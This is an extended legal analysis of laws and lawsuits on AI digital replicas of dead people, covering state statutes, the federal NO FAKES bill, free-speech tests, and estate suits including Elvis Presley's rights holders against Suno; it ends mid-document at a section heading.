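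California, New York, Illinois and Louisiana also exempt political campaigns. The 2024 Super Bowl advertisement that mimicked President Kennedy would probably be exempt in all four states. Tennessee has no such exemption, and its definition of a "person" who can be liable expressly includes political parties.

### Damages and toolmakers

California's $10,000 minimum for damages is the highest of the six states. A minimum matters most when a clip earned nothing and actual damages are hard to prove. California's may be too low to pay for a lawsuit, although the winning side can recover its legal fees. Tennessee has no minimum, but unauthorized use is a misdemeanor there, and record companies with exclusive contracts can sue. Washington lets rights holders recover noneconomic damages for a forged likeness, but the statute does not specify whose distress a court should count when the person depicted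 is dead.

Tennessee has the strictest rule for companies that make the software. It covers a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual", if the distributor knows that person's likeness or voice is being made available without authorization. A model trained only to sing like one dead star fits this description. It is less clear whether the rule covers a general voice cloner, which is not built to copy anyone in particular. An estate could argue that it does, because the software's only function is to copy particular people.

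Under Illinois law, a company is liable if it facilitates a violation after it has actual knowledge of the infringement, though a service that only stores or transmits material can avoid liability by removing it quickly. New York's amended law makes some services that display or sell works responsible if they don't remove a replica after the rights holder sends a notice.

| Law | Whose replicas after death | Commercial use needed | Knowledge needed | Minimum award | Rule for toolmakers |
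|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, as amended in 2025 | Performers with commercial value | No | Yes | $2,000 | None |
| Louisiana, 2022 | Professional performers, but not in audiovisual works | Yes | Not stated | $1,000 | None |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Everyone | Not for voices; arguably for likenesses | Yes | None | Tools made mainly to copy a particular person |
| Illinois, 2024 | Everyone | No | Yes | Not changed by the 2024 act | Those who facilitate a known violation |
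| California, 2024 | People with commercial value | No, unless subdivision (o) limits the rule | Not stated | $10,000 | None |
| Washington, 2026 | People with commercial value, and others who died since 1988 | Yes, or fundraising | Not stated | $3,000 penalty | None |

### The federal NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital replicas. Eight Democratic and eight Republican senators introduced the current version, S. 4591, on May 20, 2026, and the Judiciary Committee then replaced the text with its own. The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), gives every individual, "living or dead", a property right to authorize replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The person need not have been famous or lived in a particular state.

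The bill covers anyone who makes an unauthorized replica available to the public, whether or not for money. An ordinary defendant is liable only if they know the replica is unauthorized or deliberately avoid finding out. The exemptions resemble California's. Labeling the replica as AI-generated is not a defense. An individual owes at least $5,000, and a company at least $25,000, for each work containing the replica. Either may owe more if the rights holder proves larger losses or profits.

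The bill is less strict on software than Tennessee's law. It covers products that are primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", that have little other commercial use, or that a company markets for that purpose. It expressly protects the makers of all other tools from liability for replicas their users publish. The maker of a general video generator would be protected as a toolmaker, but could still be liable as a platform if it also hosted the clips.

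A platform would generally become liable only after it receives a notice. The process works as follows:

1. The rights holder sends a signed notice that identifies the person and the clip, and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that no exemption applies.
2. The platform removes the clip as soon as is technically and practically feasible. A site built around user uploads must also remove later copies that match the clip's digital fingerprint.
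3. The uploader can send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake. It needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury, and consent to be sued in federal court.
4. The platform may then restore the clip after at least 14 days, unless the rights holder sues first.

The notice needs only an electronic signature, but someone who posted a lawful parody has to visit a notary to contest it, and the platform can still leave the clip down. Under the bill, a person who knowingly misrepresents a material fact in the notice or the challenge to it owes at least $25,000. Sending a notice without considering the exemptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to follow the rules can owe $5,000 for every copy or showing of a replica, up to $750,000 per work.

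The bill would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except those under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. The California and Illinois laws meet that cutoff by one day. California's AB 1836 took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Davis+Gilbert, and AGORA's *Illinois HB 4875 (Publicity Act)* gives the same date for the Illinois law. The older Tennessee and Louisiana laws would also survive.

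New York's amendment took effect on December 11, 2025, too late for the bill's exception, so the bill would probably override its new claims over films and songs. It is unclear whether estates could then rely on the 2020 rule, which the amendment deleted. Washington's 2026 law is also too late for the exception, but it deals mostly with merchandise, advertising and fundraising, which the bill's override does not mention.

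The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it on the Senate floor on September 30, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, alone blocked it (Raw Story, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*). The bill was still not law in early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

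### Two deaths on March 1, 2027

Under the bill, the right lasts for ten years after death. The rights holder can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death. Each renewal requires authorized public use of the person's voice or likeness during the last two years of the current period. The rights holder must also file a notice with the Copyright Office in those two years and swear that the use took place.

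Suppose that Congress enacts this text and an actor dies on March 1, 2027. Her heirs control replicas of her until March 1, 2037 without doing anything. To keep the right, they need a use and a filing between March 1, 2035 and March 1, 2037. The renewal carries them to March 1, 2042, and the next window opens on March 1, 2040. If they never miss a window, they can renew twelve times:

10 years + (12 × 5 years) = 70 years

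The last window runs from March 2090 to March 2092, and the right ends permanently on March 1, 2097. An active estate will easily show use in every window, since it will already be licensing her image. It is more likely to lose the right by forgetting to file the notice. The bill has no grace period for a late notice, although the Copyright Office might try to add one by regulation.

Suppose a schoolteacher dies on the same day and his family publishes nothing. For the first ten years, the family has the same right as the actor's heirs, so it can send takedown notices and sue a stranger who posts a replica of him. But it has no public use to report between March 2035 and March 2037, so nobody in the family can honestly sign the sworn statement. The right ends on March 1, 2037. After that, the bill doesn't protect the family against a new replica, even if his widow is still alive.

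Heirs have less time to register if the person died at least ten years before the bill's enactment. They must show authorized use in the two years before enactment and file within 90 days after the law takes effect, which happens 180 days after enactment. The children of the singer who died in New York in the fall of 1981, for example, have no claim under that state's law. If Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027, they would have until March 27, 2028 to file. With her albums still on sale, they could gain a federal right that might last, with renewals, until the fall of 2051.

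### Does renewal by use penalize silence?

An estate may want no replicas, merchandise or advertisements. A rule that rewards use seems to force such an estate to choose between its wishes and its right. The version of S. 4591 that senators introduced in May did not resolve this problem because it required "active and authorized public use" without explaining what counted.

The committee added a provision under which the commercial availability of a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person is readily identifiable counts by itself as active and authorized use. The actor's heirs could therefore refuse every offer for 70 years and still renew just by filing the notice, as long as someone was selling or streaming one of her films. The seller could be a studio that has never dealt with the heirs.

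Tennessee had already adopted the same idea in the ELVIS Act, under which the commercial availability of an old recording or film counts as use for the two-year non-use rule. The rule is now much less of a threat to a singer's family than it was under the 1984 statute, because the family can turn down all merchandise while her albums remain on sale.

Both rules favor people who left recordings that somebody sells. They protect a preacher whose recorded sermons are on sale, but not a novelist who avoided cameras or a private person such as the schoolteacher. His family might get around the federal rule by offering a home video online for a dollar, because the bill does not require that anyone buy the work or that the dead person be its main subject. A free memorial page might also count as public use "in interstate or foreign commerce", but this is less certain, and the Copyright Office could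 interpret the renewal rules. Either approach would require a family to publish something in order to protect its privacy.

Louisiana's law is harsher on such a family. The right can end after any three consecutive years without commercial use following the death, and the statute has no clause that counts old recordings. If the schoolteacher had lived there, his family could lose the right by March 1, 2030.

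There is a reasonable case for letting unused rights expire. A filmmaker should not have to search for the grandchildren of someone whose family stopped caring decades ago, and a public register of active claims shortens the search. But the filing requirement alone provides most of this benefit. Congress could let heirs renew by filing a notice that they want no replicas, and a filmmaker could learn from it who holds the right and that they refuse. Requiring use as well frees more likenesses for the public, but mostly by taking the right from families who aren't selling anything that uses the likeness.

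Once the federal right lapsed, the schoolteacher's family would have to rely on state law. In Illinois, the family might still have a claim, because the state's replica paragraph protects private people, requires no use and states no end date. In California, the family would never have had a state claim unless his identity had commercial value when he died or gained it because of his death.

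## Expressive uses and free speech

A state can give a family rights over a dead comedian's voice, but the First Amendment limits how far those rights can restrict speech. A filmmaker who uses the voice without permission may therefore win in court even if the family's right is valid. It is hard to predict how often that will happen with AI replicas, because the leading cases are about actors, drawings and impersonators. In *Deepfakes* (Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues, 2026), the symposium issue of a Columbia law journal, Motion Picture Association lawyer Benjamin Sheffner wrote that he knew of no lawsuit under the new replica laws.

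### The case against a veto for heirs

The argument for freedom to depict the dead runs roughly as follows:

1. History, satire and fiction need real people, and many of those people are dead.
2. Nobody can defame the dead, so even a false portrayal does them no injury that the law recognizes.
3. Heirs want flattering portraits.
4. Heirs who can veto portrayals will therefore suppress valuable speech without preventing any recognized injury.

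The best-known defense of using real people is Chief Justice Bird's opinion in *Guglielmi v. Spelling-Goldberg Productions* (1979), a companion case to *Lugosi* in the California Supreme Court. In 1975, 49 years after the silent film star Rudolph Valentino died, ABC broadcast *Legend of Valentino: A Romantic Fiction*. A man who said he was Valentino's nephew and heir sued the producers. The court rejected his claim in a few lines because, under *Lugosi*, the right had died with Valentino. Bird would have let the right last fifty years after death, so she thought the nephew could have inherited it, but she would still have ruled against him on free speech grounds. Only two other justices signed her opinion, but the same court later relied on its reasoning.

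Bird argued that a novelist may make a point more persuasively by using people readers already know, and that making authors prove they needed a celebrity would amount to censorship. She considered the producers' profit motive irrelevant because the First Amendment also protects people who publish for money. She also rejected the claim that fiction damages the value of a famous name more than truth does, because an accurate biography can satisfy the public's curiosity and leave the heirs with nothing to sell, while a novel may revive that curiosity.

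This shows that storytellers need to be able to portray Valentino, but it is less clear that they need a computer-generated copy of his face. Franco Nero played him in the 1975 film, and a rule against unlicensed replicas would still let filmmakers use actors, archive footage, his name and his life story. But Bird counted the manner of expression as part of free speech, and a student satirist may be able to afford a replica but not an actor and a make-up artist.

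Under US law, the dead generally cannot be defamed, and Sheffner builds a constitutional argument on this rule. He argues that publicity laws restrict speech because of its content, so courts should uphold them only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Protecting living performers' jobs might be such an interest, but this reason does not apply to performers who have died. He thinks letting heirs sue over a dead person's dignity would radically change American law.

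The lack of a defamation claim for the dead rules out only one reason for regulation. Viewers have an interest in knowing whether a recording is real, and living actors may not want to compete for parts with replicas of dead stars such as Humphrey Bogart. Rieder (2025) argues in *How to Fight Zombies* that California has long recognized an interest in preventing the exploitation of dead public figures' images, and that this interest should extend to replicas. But an interest is not compelling just because a state has recognized it. Without a defamation claim, the family's best way to object to invented words is the right of publicity, but a court then has reason to suspect that the family is bringing a defamation claim under another name.

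The evidence that heirs want flattering portraits is mostly anecdotal. Sheffner worries about corporate rights holders such as CMG Worldwide, an agency whose roughly 270 listed clients include Albert Einstein, Rosa Parks and Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900. Such a company earns its money from licenses, so it may care more about the fee than about whether the portrait is flattering. A rights holder's control can still change a film. For *Selma* (2014), Ava DuVernay had to write new speeches for Martin Luther King Jr. because his estate had already licensed the film rights to the real ones. That was a copyright problem, but a right over replicas would give estates similar leverage over a dead person's voice.

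Most replica laws exempt biography, satire and news, so they give heirs less than a veto over portrayals. A filmmaker may still have to prove in court that an exemption applies. Sheffner cites a convicted murderer's suit over a television docudrama, which took eight years in the New York courts. A court barred the broadcast, though that order was later overturned. The plaintiff was alive, but an estate could put a producer through the same kind of litigation, and many producers would rather pay for a license. The free speech argument therefore succeeds against a general right to forbid portrayals of the dead, but it is much weaker against a narrow rule on replicas that people mistake for genuine recordings.

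### Where courts have drawn the line

The US Supreme Court has decided only one right of publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). A television station had shown a human cannonball's entire fifteen-second act on the news, and the Court ruled five to four for the performer. He was alive, and the station had broadcast his actual performance. The decision gives little guidance on imitations, so lower courts have developed several tests.

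In *Estate of Presley v. Russen* (1981), a New Jersey case, Elvis Presley's estate objected to *The Big El Show*, a concert in which an impersonator sang Presley's songs in Presley's style. Judge Brotman asked whether the show mainly contributed information or creative work to society, or mainly exploited Presley commercially. He thought a skillful copy added little, and he found no parody or criticism in the show. He concluded that the estate would probably win its publicity claim, but he did not stop the show on that ground because the estate had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm before trial.

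Twenty years later, the California Supreme Court's *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001) replaced this loose weighing of purposes with the transformative use test. Gary Saderup had sold lithographs and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, who were all dead. The company that owned their publicity rights sued, and a trial judge awarded it $75,000. The state supreme court agreed that the First Amendment can protect a picture on a T-shirt but upheld the award.

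The California Supreme Court borrowed the idea of transformation from copyright's fair use doctrine. It later summarized the test in *Winter v. DC Comics*, saying that the First Amendment protects a work that adds enough creative elements to become "something more than a mere celebrity likeness or imitation". The court thought Saderup had used his skill only to produce a faithful portrait, and contrasted his drawing with Andy Warhol's silkscreens, which distort celebrity photographs to comment on fame. *Winter* was an easier case because the comic book had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, who were both alive, into half-human, half-worm villains.

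A work can be transformative without mocking its subject. According to a passage of *Comedy III* reproduced in *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)*, transformation can take forms as different as factual reporting and fictionalized portrayal. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court rules Three Stooges T-shirts are not protected art* (2001) describes the key question as whether a work derives primarily from the celebrity's fame. The court gave that question a smaller role. A negative answer can settle a close case in the artist's favor, but a work that does derive primarily from fame may still be transformative.

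Not every court adopted the test. In *Rosa and Raymond Parks Institute for Self Development v. Target* (2016), a federal appeals court applied Michigan law to Target's sale of books about Rosa Parks, a film about her and a collage-style plaque with her picture. The institute that owned her publicity rights had not given permission. The court ruled for Target without asking how far the plaque transformed her picture. Michigan law protects discussion of matters of public interest, and the court thought the civil rights movement could not be discussed without mentioning Parks. A plaque of Parks is not obviously more expressive than the plastic bust of King that Georgia's highest court treated as ordinary merchandise in 1982.

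### Four works about one comedian

Suppose a comedian died in 2010 while domiciled in California, and his heirs hold his publicity rights until 2080. Four people each use a replica of him without asking the heirs. A court applying *Comedy III* would first decide whether each work is expressive or just advertises something else. If it is expressive, the court would compare what the maker added with what the maker copied. If that comparison is close, the court would ask whether the work is valuable mainly because the comedian is famous.

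The first person makes a labeled parody in which the comedian, now an angel, complains to management about the quality of the harps. The parody uses his likeness as raw material for a joke about him, and the First Amendment should protect it. The label helps less than one might expect, because the test in *Comedy III* depends on what the artist added. Labeling a faithful imitation "AI" does not make it transformative.

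If a studio made a biographical film with a digital replica of a dead comedian in the lead, a judge who considered the film as a whole would probably find it transformative, because the script, direction, sets and other performances would all be new. But in *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court held that the other elements of a video game did not transform its avatars of a living rock band, because the avatars were exact likenesses doing what the band was famous for. The comedian's heirs could make the same argument about long scenes in which the replica performs stand-up. The studio would rely on *De Havilland v. FX* (2018), in which another California appeals court doubted that the transformative-use test, which was designed for merchandise, suits films at all, and the studio would probably win.

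The new stand-up routine is the hardest of the four. A writer produces an hour of new jokes about current events and has a clone of the comedian's voice deliver them. The jokes are a real creative contribution, whereas *The Big El Show* had no new songs. But the writer has copied the comedian's voice, timing and type of performance, and people listen mainly because they miss him. If the routine does not comment on him, a court would probably side with the heirs. George Carlin's estate sued over a routine of this kind in 2024, but the case ended without a ruling on the question.

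Finally, suppose a company has the replica recommend a mattress. This is an advertisement, so the heirs should win even if the script is funny. An advertisement for the biographical film is different. Bird thought in *Guglielmi* that it would be illogical to let producers show a film but forbid them to promote it.

### Should realism matter?

In *De Havilland*, the actress Olivia de Havilland, then 100, sued over a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. The trial judge let the case go ahead partly because the portrayal was realistic. The appeals court reversed, objecting that under such a rule, "the more realistic the portrayal, the more actionable the expressive work would be".

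Replica laws impose liability only for realistic depictions. A producer needs no permission to film Gary Oldman as Winston Churchill in prosthetics, as Joe Wright did in *Darkest Hour* (2017). If software had put Churchill's face on Oldman instead, the result could count as a digital replica, and the producer would have to rely on an exemption for biography, even though the script and the audience's experience might be almost identical.

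There are two good reasons to treat a digital replica differently from an actor's performance. One is that viewers know Oldman is acting, but they may take a replica for a recording of something that happened. This is a practical concern, since voice clones fooled most listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues. However, it mainly supports a rule against deception, and even that rule would need care. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that falsity alone does not put speech outside the First Amendment. A rule aimed at fraud or another specific harm would be safer than one that covers every false impression.

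Another reason to restrict realistic replicas is that they can supply the kind of performance people used to pay the comedian for, which is close to the Supreme Court's concern in *Zacchini*. This argument is strongest for living performers, who can lose work. A dead comedian's heirs may sell fewer old recordings, but a gifted impressionist could cause the same loss without a computer. Realism should therefore count as evidence that a work deceives people or replaces the original performances. It is a poor reason for liability by itself, because a clearly labeled film can be realistic without doing either.

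### What the exceptions cover

Statutory exceptions are supposed to spare filmmakers these arguments, but their wording varies, and the differences can decide a case. Bigman's *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment* compares the laws of New York and California with the federal bills. New York exempts "a representation of a deceased performer as themself", except in a live musical performance. A video in which a replica appears as the comedian and tells new jokes seems to fit this exemption. The heirs could reply that the law allows only "some degree of fictionalization", and that an invented routine is entirely fictional.

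California has no such general exception, and a new comedy special is not a documentary or a biography. The heirs of a comedian domiciled in Manhattan may therefore have to tolerate a special that they could have stopped if the comedian had been domiciled in Los Angeles.

The laws also differ on when a filmmaker loses the exemption for creating a false impression of authenticity. Suppose a documentary director finds a dead novelist's letters and has a cloned voice read them without telling the audience. In California, she loses the exemption only if she intended viewers to think the novelist had made the recording and they did think so. The U.S. Senate committee's version of NO FAKES does not require intent, so she could lose it through carelessness. New York's exceptions, as Bigman quotes them, contain no condition about false impressions of authenticity.

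Under NO FAKES, labeling a replica is not a defense in itself, but a clear label can preserve the exemption for a biography or documentary because it prevents the false impression that the replica is real. The outcome is less clear when someone else posts a scene from the film without the label. That person would have trouble claiming the exemption, but the director would have a good argument that she did not create the false impression.

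NO FAKES is narrower than the New York and California laws in other ways:

- A replica in a news broadcast must be the subject of the report or materially relevant to it.
- A cloned singing voice on a film's soundtrack does not get the biography exemption, except to the extent that the First Amendment protects it. A film about a dead singer could show her digital face under the exemption, but her new vocals would need a constitutional argument.
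- None of the exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.
- Satire, parody and criticism must be "consistent with the public interest in bona fide" work of that kind.

The last condition could be read as a general statement that genuine satire benefits the public, or as letting a judge decide whether a particular joke serves the public interest. A judge would probably choose the first reading to avoid a constitutional problem, but a platform's lawyer may not want to rely on that.

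The table applies the exceptions to the four works about the comedian. The New York column assumes that he was domiciled there.

| Work | Transformative use test | New York exception | California exception | NO FAKES exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled parody | Protects it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "bona fide" |
| Biographical film | Probably protects it | Yes | Yes, unless the maker intends to pass it off as authentic and succeeds | Yes, unless it seems authentic |
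| New stand-up routine | Probably does not protect it | Arguably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Mattress advertisement | Does not protect it | No | No | No |

### The 2026 dispute over NO FAKES

Opponents of NO FAKES worry mostly that lawful clips would be removed before any judge applied the bill's exceptions. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this case in *Tell Congress* (2026), shortly before the Senate Judiciary Committee voted. She argued that the bill would sweep in parody, news and criticism, and that its penalties for bad-faith takedowns were too weak to deter anyone malicious.

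Trendacosta overstated the bill's reach. She described it as creating a property right in a person's "general style", but it covers only highly realistic copies of a voice or visual likeness. She also wrote that platforms would essentially have to filter for anything that might be a replica. The bill requires sites built around user uploads to block later copies of a file that someone has already reported, which is a much smaller task.

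In June, EFF signed a coalition letter with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups that raises a more serious problem: a platform that receives a complaint has to judge whether the clip is satire, and the bill does not protect it if it judges wrongly. The groups call this a "heckler's veto", because someone who dislikes a lawful clip can often get it removed by complaining. A platform that tries in good faith to follow the rules is unlikely to owe the maximum penalty EFF warned of, $750,000 per work, for a single mistake about a parody. But deleting the parody costs the platform almost nothing, so most platforms would probably delete it.

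The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also signed the letter. It had earlier warned that the NO FAKES Act would give the families of public figures "enduring control over how they can be portrayed in history". That overstates the bill's effect on books and films. The bill does not cover written history, it exempts biography, and the right lapses after ten years unless the heirs renew it. FIRE's warning is more convincing for short online videos. An agency that manages the rights of hundreds of dead celebrities can send complaints in bulk, while an amateur historian has to find a notary to challenge the removal of a labeled clip of Rosa Parks.

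The sponsors reply that they have already dealt with these concerns. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, who introduced the bill, called it a "real compromise" in committee, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Supporters point to the bill's exemptions and its process for challenging removals. Rep. Salazar's office notes that the May 2026 version added free speech safeguards and exempted libraries, archives and research institutions. Some committee members raised concerns, including Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla, although Padilla thought the text had improved substantially.

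Cruz voted for the bill in committee but blocked Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass it in September. According to Raw Story, he argued that it might cover satire like *The Onion*'s, or the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares on social media. A court would very likely consider an *Onion* video genuine satire, but political videos support Cruz's argument better. Four states exempt political campaigns from their replica laws, but NO FAKES does not. A campaign that made a video of a dead president endorsing its candidate would have to call it commentary or rely directly on the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

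Blackburn answered that the bill would not threaten free speech and described it as a tool against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Her answer does not address Cruz's objection, because the bill also covers labeled replicas that deceive nobody. The sponsors could address more of it by exempting political speech, removing the words "bona fide", and protecting platforms that leave a clip up because they reasonably believe it is satire. Cruz told Blackburn he was happy to work with her but objected "at least as of now".

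## Lawsuits brought by estates over AI depictions

Estates have filed very few lawsuits over AI depictions, and no American court appears to have decided one on its merits. The best-known case settled after about ten weeks. The largest, over Elvis Presley's voice, began in November 2026. Some suits about older techniques, such as human impersonators and film effects, offer some guidance because they raise the same legal questions.

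### George Carlin and the *Dudesy* podcast

The comedian Will Sasso and the writer Chad Kultgen hosted *Dudesy*, a podcast supposedly run by an AI of the same name. In January 2024 they released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour of new stand-up in a voice like that of Carlin, who had died in 2008. At the start, the Dudesy character told listeners that they would hear an impersonation it had developed by listening to Carlin's material.

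Carlin's executor and the company that owns his copyrights sued in federal court in Los Angeles on January 25. They claimed that the special violated his right of publicity and that its makers had infringed copyright by copying decades of his routines to train the AI. Within days, Sasso's spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that Dudesy was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the whole special himself.

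The copyright claim depended partly on whether a person or an AI model wrote the jokes. Copyright does not protect style, so a writer may study Carlin's routines and write new jokes in his manner, but someone who feeds the routines into a model has copied them and would need a defense such as fair use. The publicity claim was less affected because it concerned Carlin's voice and identity, and listeners heard the same voice whoever wrote the jokes.

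The hosts settled on April 2, before a judge had considered any defense or anyone had to testify about who wrote the script. They agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. The parties did not disclose whether the settlement included a payment.

The hosts had a stronger defense than their quick settlement suggests. California's postmortem statute still exempted entertainment when they released the special, and the governor did not sign the state's replica law until that September. The makers of a similar special today would have a weaker defense under the statute, but they could still raise the First Amendment, and no court has ruled on that argument for a routine like this one.

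### Peter Cushing in *Rogue One*

Peter Cushing's estate had agreed to his digital re-creation in *Rogue One*, which makes the dispute over it unusual. The lawsuit came from Tyburn Film Productions, whose founder, Kevin Francis, had been a friend of Cushing's. Francis relied on a 1993 agreement, made the year before the actor died. He said it prevented anyone from re-creating Cushing through special effects without Tyburn's consent.

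English law has no right of publicity, for the living or the dead. Tyburn could claim that Cushing's side had broken his promise, but Lucasfilm, which made the film, had promised Tyburn nothing. Tyburn therefore accused Lucasfilm and a related production company of unjust enrichment, which requires showing that the defendant gained at the claimant's expense and that it would be unjust to keep the gain. The film companies pointed to Cushing's original *Star Wars* contract and the estate's permission, and asked the High Court to throw out the claim without a trial.

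A High Court judge refused to dismiss Tyburn's claim before trial. In September 2024 a deputy judge, Tom Mitcheson, dismissed the film companies' appeal against that refusal. He thought it was hard to define the limits of a developing area of law before the facts had been established. He did not decide that Tyburn was right, so a trial judge or a higher court could still reject the claim.

There is good reason to be skeptical of Tyburn's claim, because if Tyburn can collect from a studio that never signed its agreement, a private contract has much the same effect as a right of publicity, which English law has declined to create. Tyburn would answer that it held a valuable veto and lost the fee it could have charged for waiving it.

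The case also shows that an estate's consent may not be enough. Cushing's agreement with Tyburn allegedly covered new performances, which Arndt says old contracts rarely do. But the studio had not signed the agreement and might not have known about it.

### Human impersonators

Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Tennessee in November 2025 over a national advertising campaign tied to the college football season. The estate alleges that an advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to sound as much like Cash as possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). GW Law's case database identifies the singer as Shawn Barker and the song as "Go the Distance".

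The estate relies on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, although a human singer, not AI, performed the vocal in Coca-Cola's advertisement. If a court agrees that the act covers imitations by human singers, estates suing AI companies under it will have less to prove about how the software works, because it will be enough that the public hears a recognizable imitation. The case is unlikely to settle how far the act can restrict a song or a film, because it concerns an advertisement.

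An estate can also be accused of misleading the public. After *Michael*, a posthumous Michael Jackson album, came out in 2010, a fan, Vera Serova, sued Sony and the estate, alleging that an impersonator had sung several of the tracks. D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* recounts that the California Supreme Court held that Sony's marketing statements about the singer could be actionable under consumer protection law. Sony and the estate later pulled the disputed songs from streaming services and settled. Serova's complaint was that she had paid for something other than what the label promised, so she did not need a right in Jackson's voice. A fan could make the same complaint about an AI vocal that an estate sold as a lost recording.

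### Elvis Presley's rights holders against Suno

On November 6, 2026, a group of rights holders led by Elvis Presley Enterprises sued Suno in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Suno's software turns a short text prompt into a complete song, including vocals. Elvis Presley Enterprises belongs to Authentic Brands Group, a licensing company, according to Costa's *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (2026). Authentic and Raleigh Music Publishing are also plaintiffs, according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026).

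The 51-page complaint concerns both Presley's identity and copyright. The plaintiffs say Suno lets users make songs in a voice that listeners will recognize as Presley's, and that it trained its models on their works without permission. They also accuse Suno of getting around technical copy protection and of removing or altering copyright information, according to So (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*.

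#### The recordings

The plaintiffs' main evidence is a set of nearly 50 recordings, to which the Raleigh plaintiffs add three examples involving their own songs. Some exhibits are videos of the platform producing songs in a Presley-like voice. Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, quotes the plaintiffs' description of them as "synthetic and unlicensed uses of Elvis' voice and likeness" and their claim that there are "hundreds to thousands more like it". Costa adds that the complaint describes Presley's voice in detail, including its "warm velvety resonance" and the way he changed technique within a song.

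Recordings are better evidence than a theory about what a model has stored, because a judge or jury can listen to them. But the plaintiffs chose these examples, and much will depend on what someone had to type to get them. Suno has a serious problem if a plain request for a 1950s rock ballad produces Presley's voice, though it can blame the user if the plaintiffs had to work around its filters. According to Costa, the plaintiffs say that as recently as October, lyrics containing Presley's name were enough to produce an Elvis-like vocal.

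#### Is Suno a tool for making Elvis songs?

The plaintiffs sued in California but had good reason to rely on Tennessee law, because California's statute does not cover Presley, whose home was in Memphis when he died. His Tennessee right has probably survived, since few dead people have had their names and faces licensed as steadily.

The ELVIS Act's rule for toolmakers fits Suno poorly. As Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* points out, the rule covers only software whose "primary purpose or function" is to imitate a particular person. Suno's software makes songs of every kind, most of which presumably sound like no particular person. The plaintiffs could argue that its function is to produce Presley's voice on request, but that reading would cover almost any general voice or music generator and leave the word "primary" with little meaning.

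The act's ban on knowingly making someone's voice available to the public without authorization looks more promising because the plaintiffs would not need to show what the software is mainly for. They would still need to show that Suno itself, and not only its users, made the vocals available to the public. Knowledge should be easier to prove for songs generated after November 6, since Suno has now received the complaint. The plaintiffs also rely on Tennessee's common-law right of publicity, which may help if a court reads the statute narrowly.

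#### Suno's reply

Suno told reporters that its product is meant for creating original music, not for trading on anyone's name or likeness. It said it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs, and that outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics for misuse (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

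The company has given a fuller defense in another case. In August 2026 the singer Jason Isbell and other living musicians filed a class action accusing Suno of encoding artists' identities in its model. Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case on November 3, three days before Presley's rights holders sued. Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, describes its main arguments:

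- **How prompts work.** Suno says it replaces an artist's name with descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Isbell's side says users can defeat the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name.
- **Free speech.** Suno compares a prompt to a music producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argues that the First Amendment protects naming an artist as shorthand for a sound.
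- **Federal copyright law.** Congress chose not to protect artistic style, so Suno argues that states cannot do so under another name.

These arguments are strongest when the output shares only a genre with the artist. Isbell's side accepts this, and their complaint disclaims any right over a "genre, style, or musical idea", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. A producer who asks for an Isbell vibe usually gets another singer's voice. The arguments are weaker when people recognize Presley himself in a recording. The plaintiffs in the Presley case also call Suno's claim that artist names are merely genre shorthand "unequivocally false", according to Costa.

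Being in a federal court in California should help the plaintiffs with the copyright argument, because Ninth Circuit decisions are binding there. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument when Bette Midler and Tom Waits sued over human soundalikes. Suno could answer that those cases involved advertisements, whereas its users are making songs.

*16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that by November 30 the judge had refused to dismiss Isbell's case, and The Chicks and 15 other artists had joined it. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Suno violated anyone's rights, and the judge in the Presley case doesn't have to follow it.

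#### Where the money is

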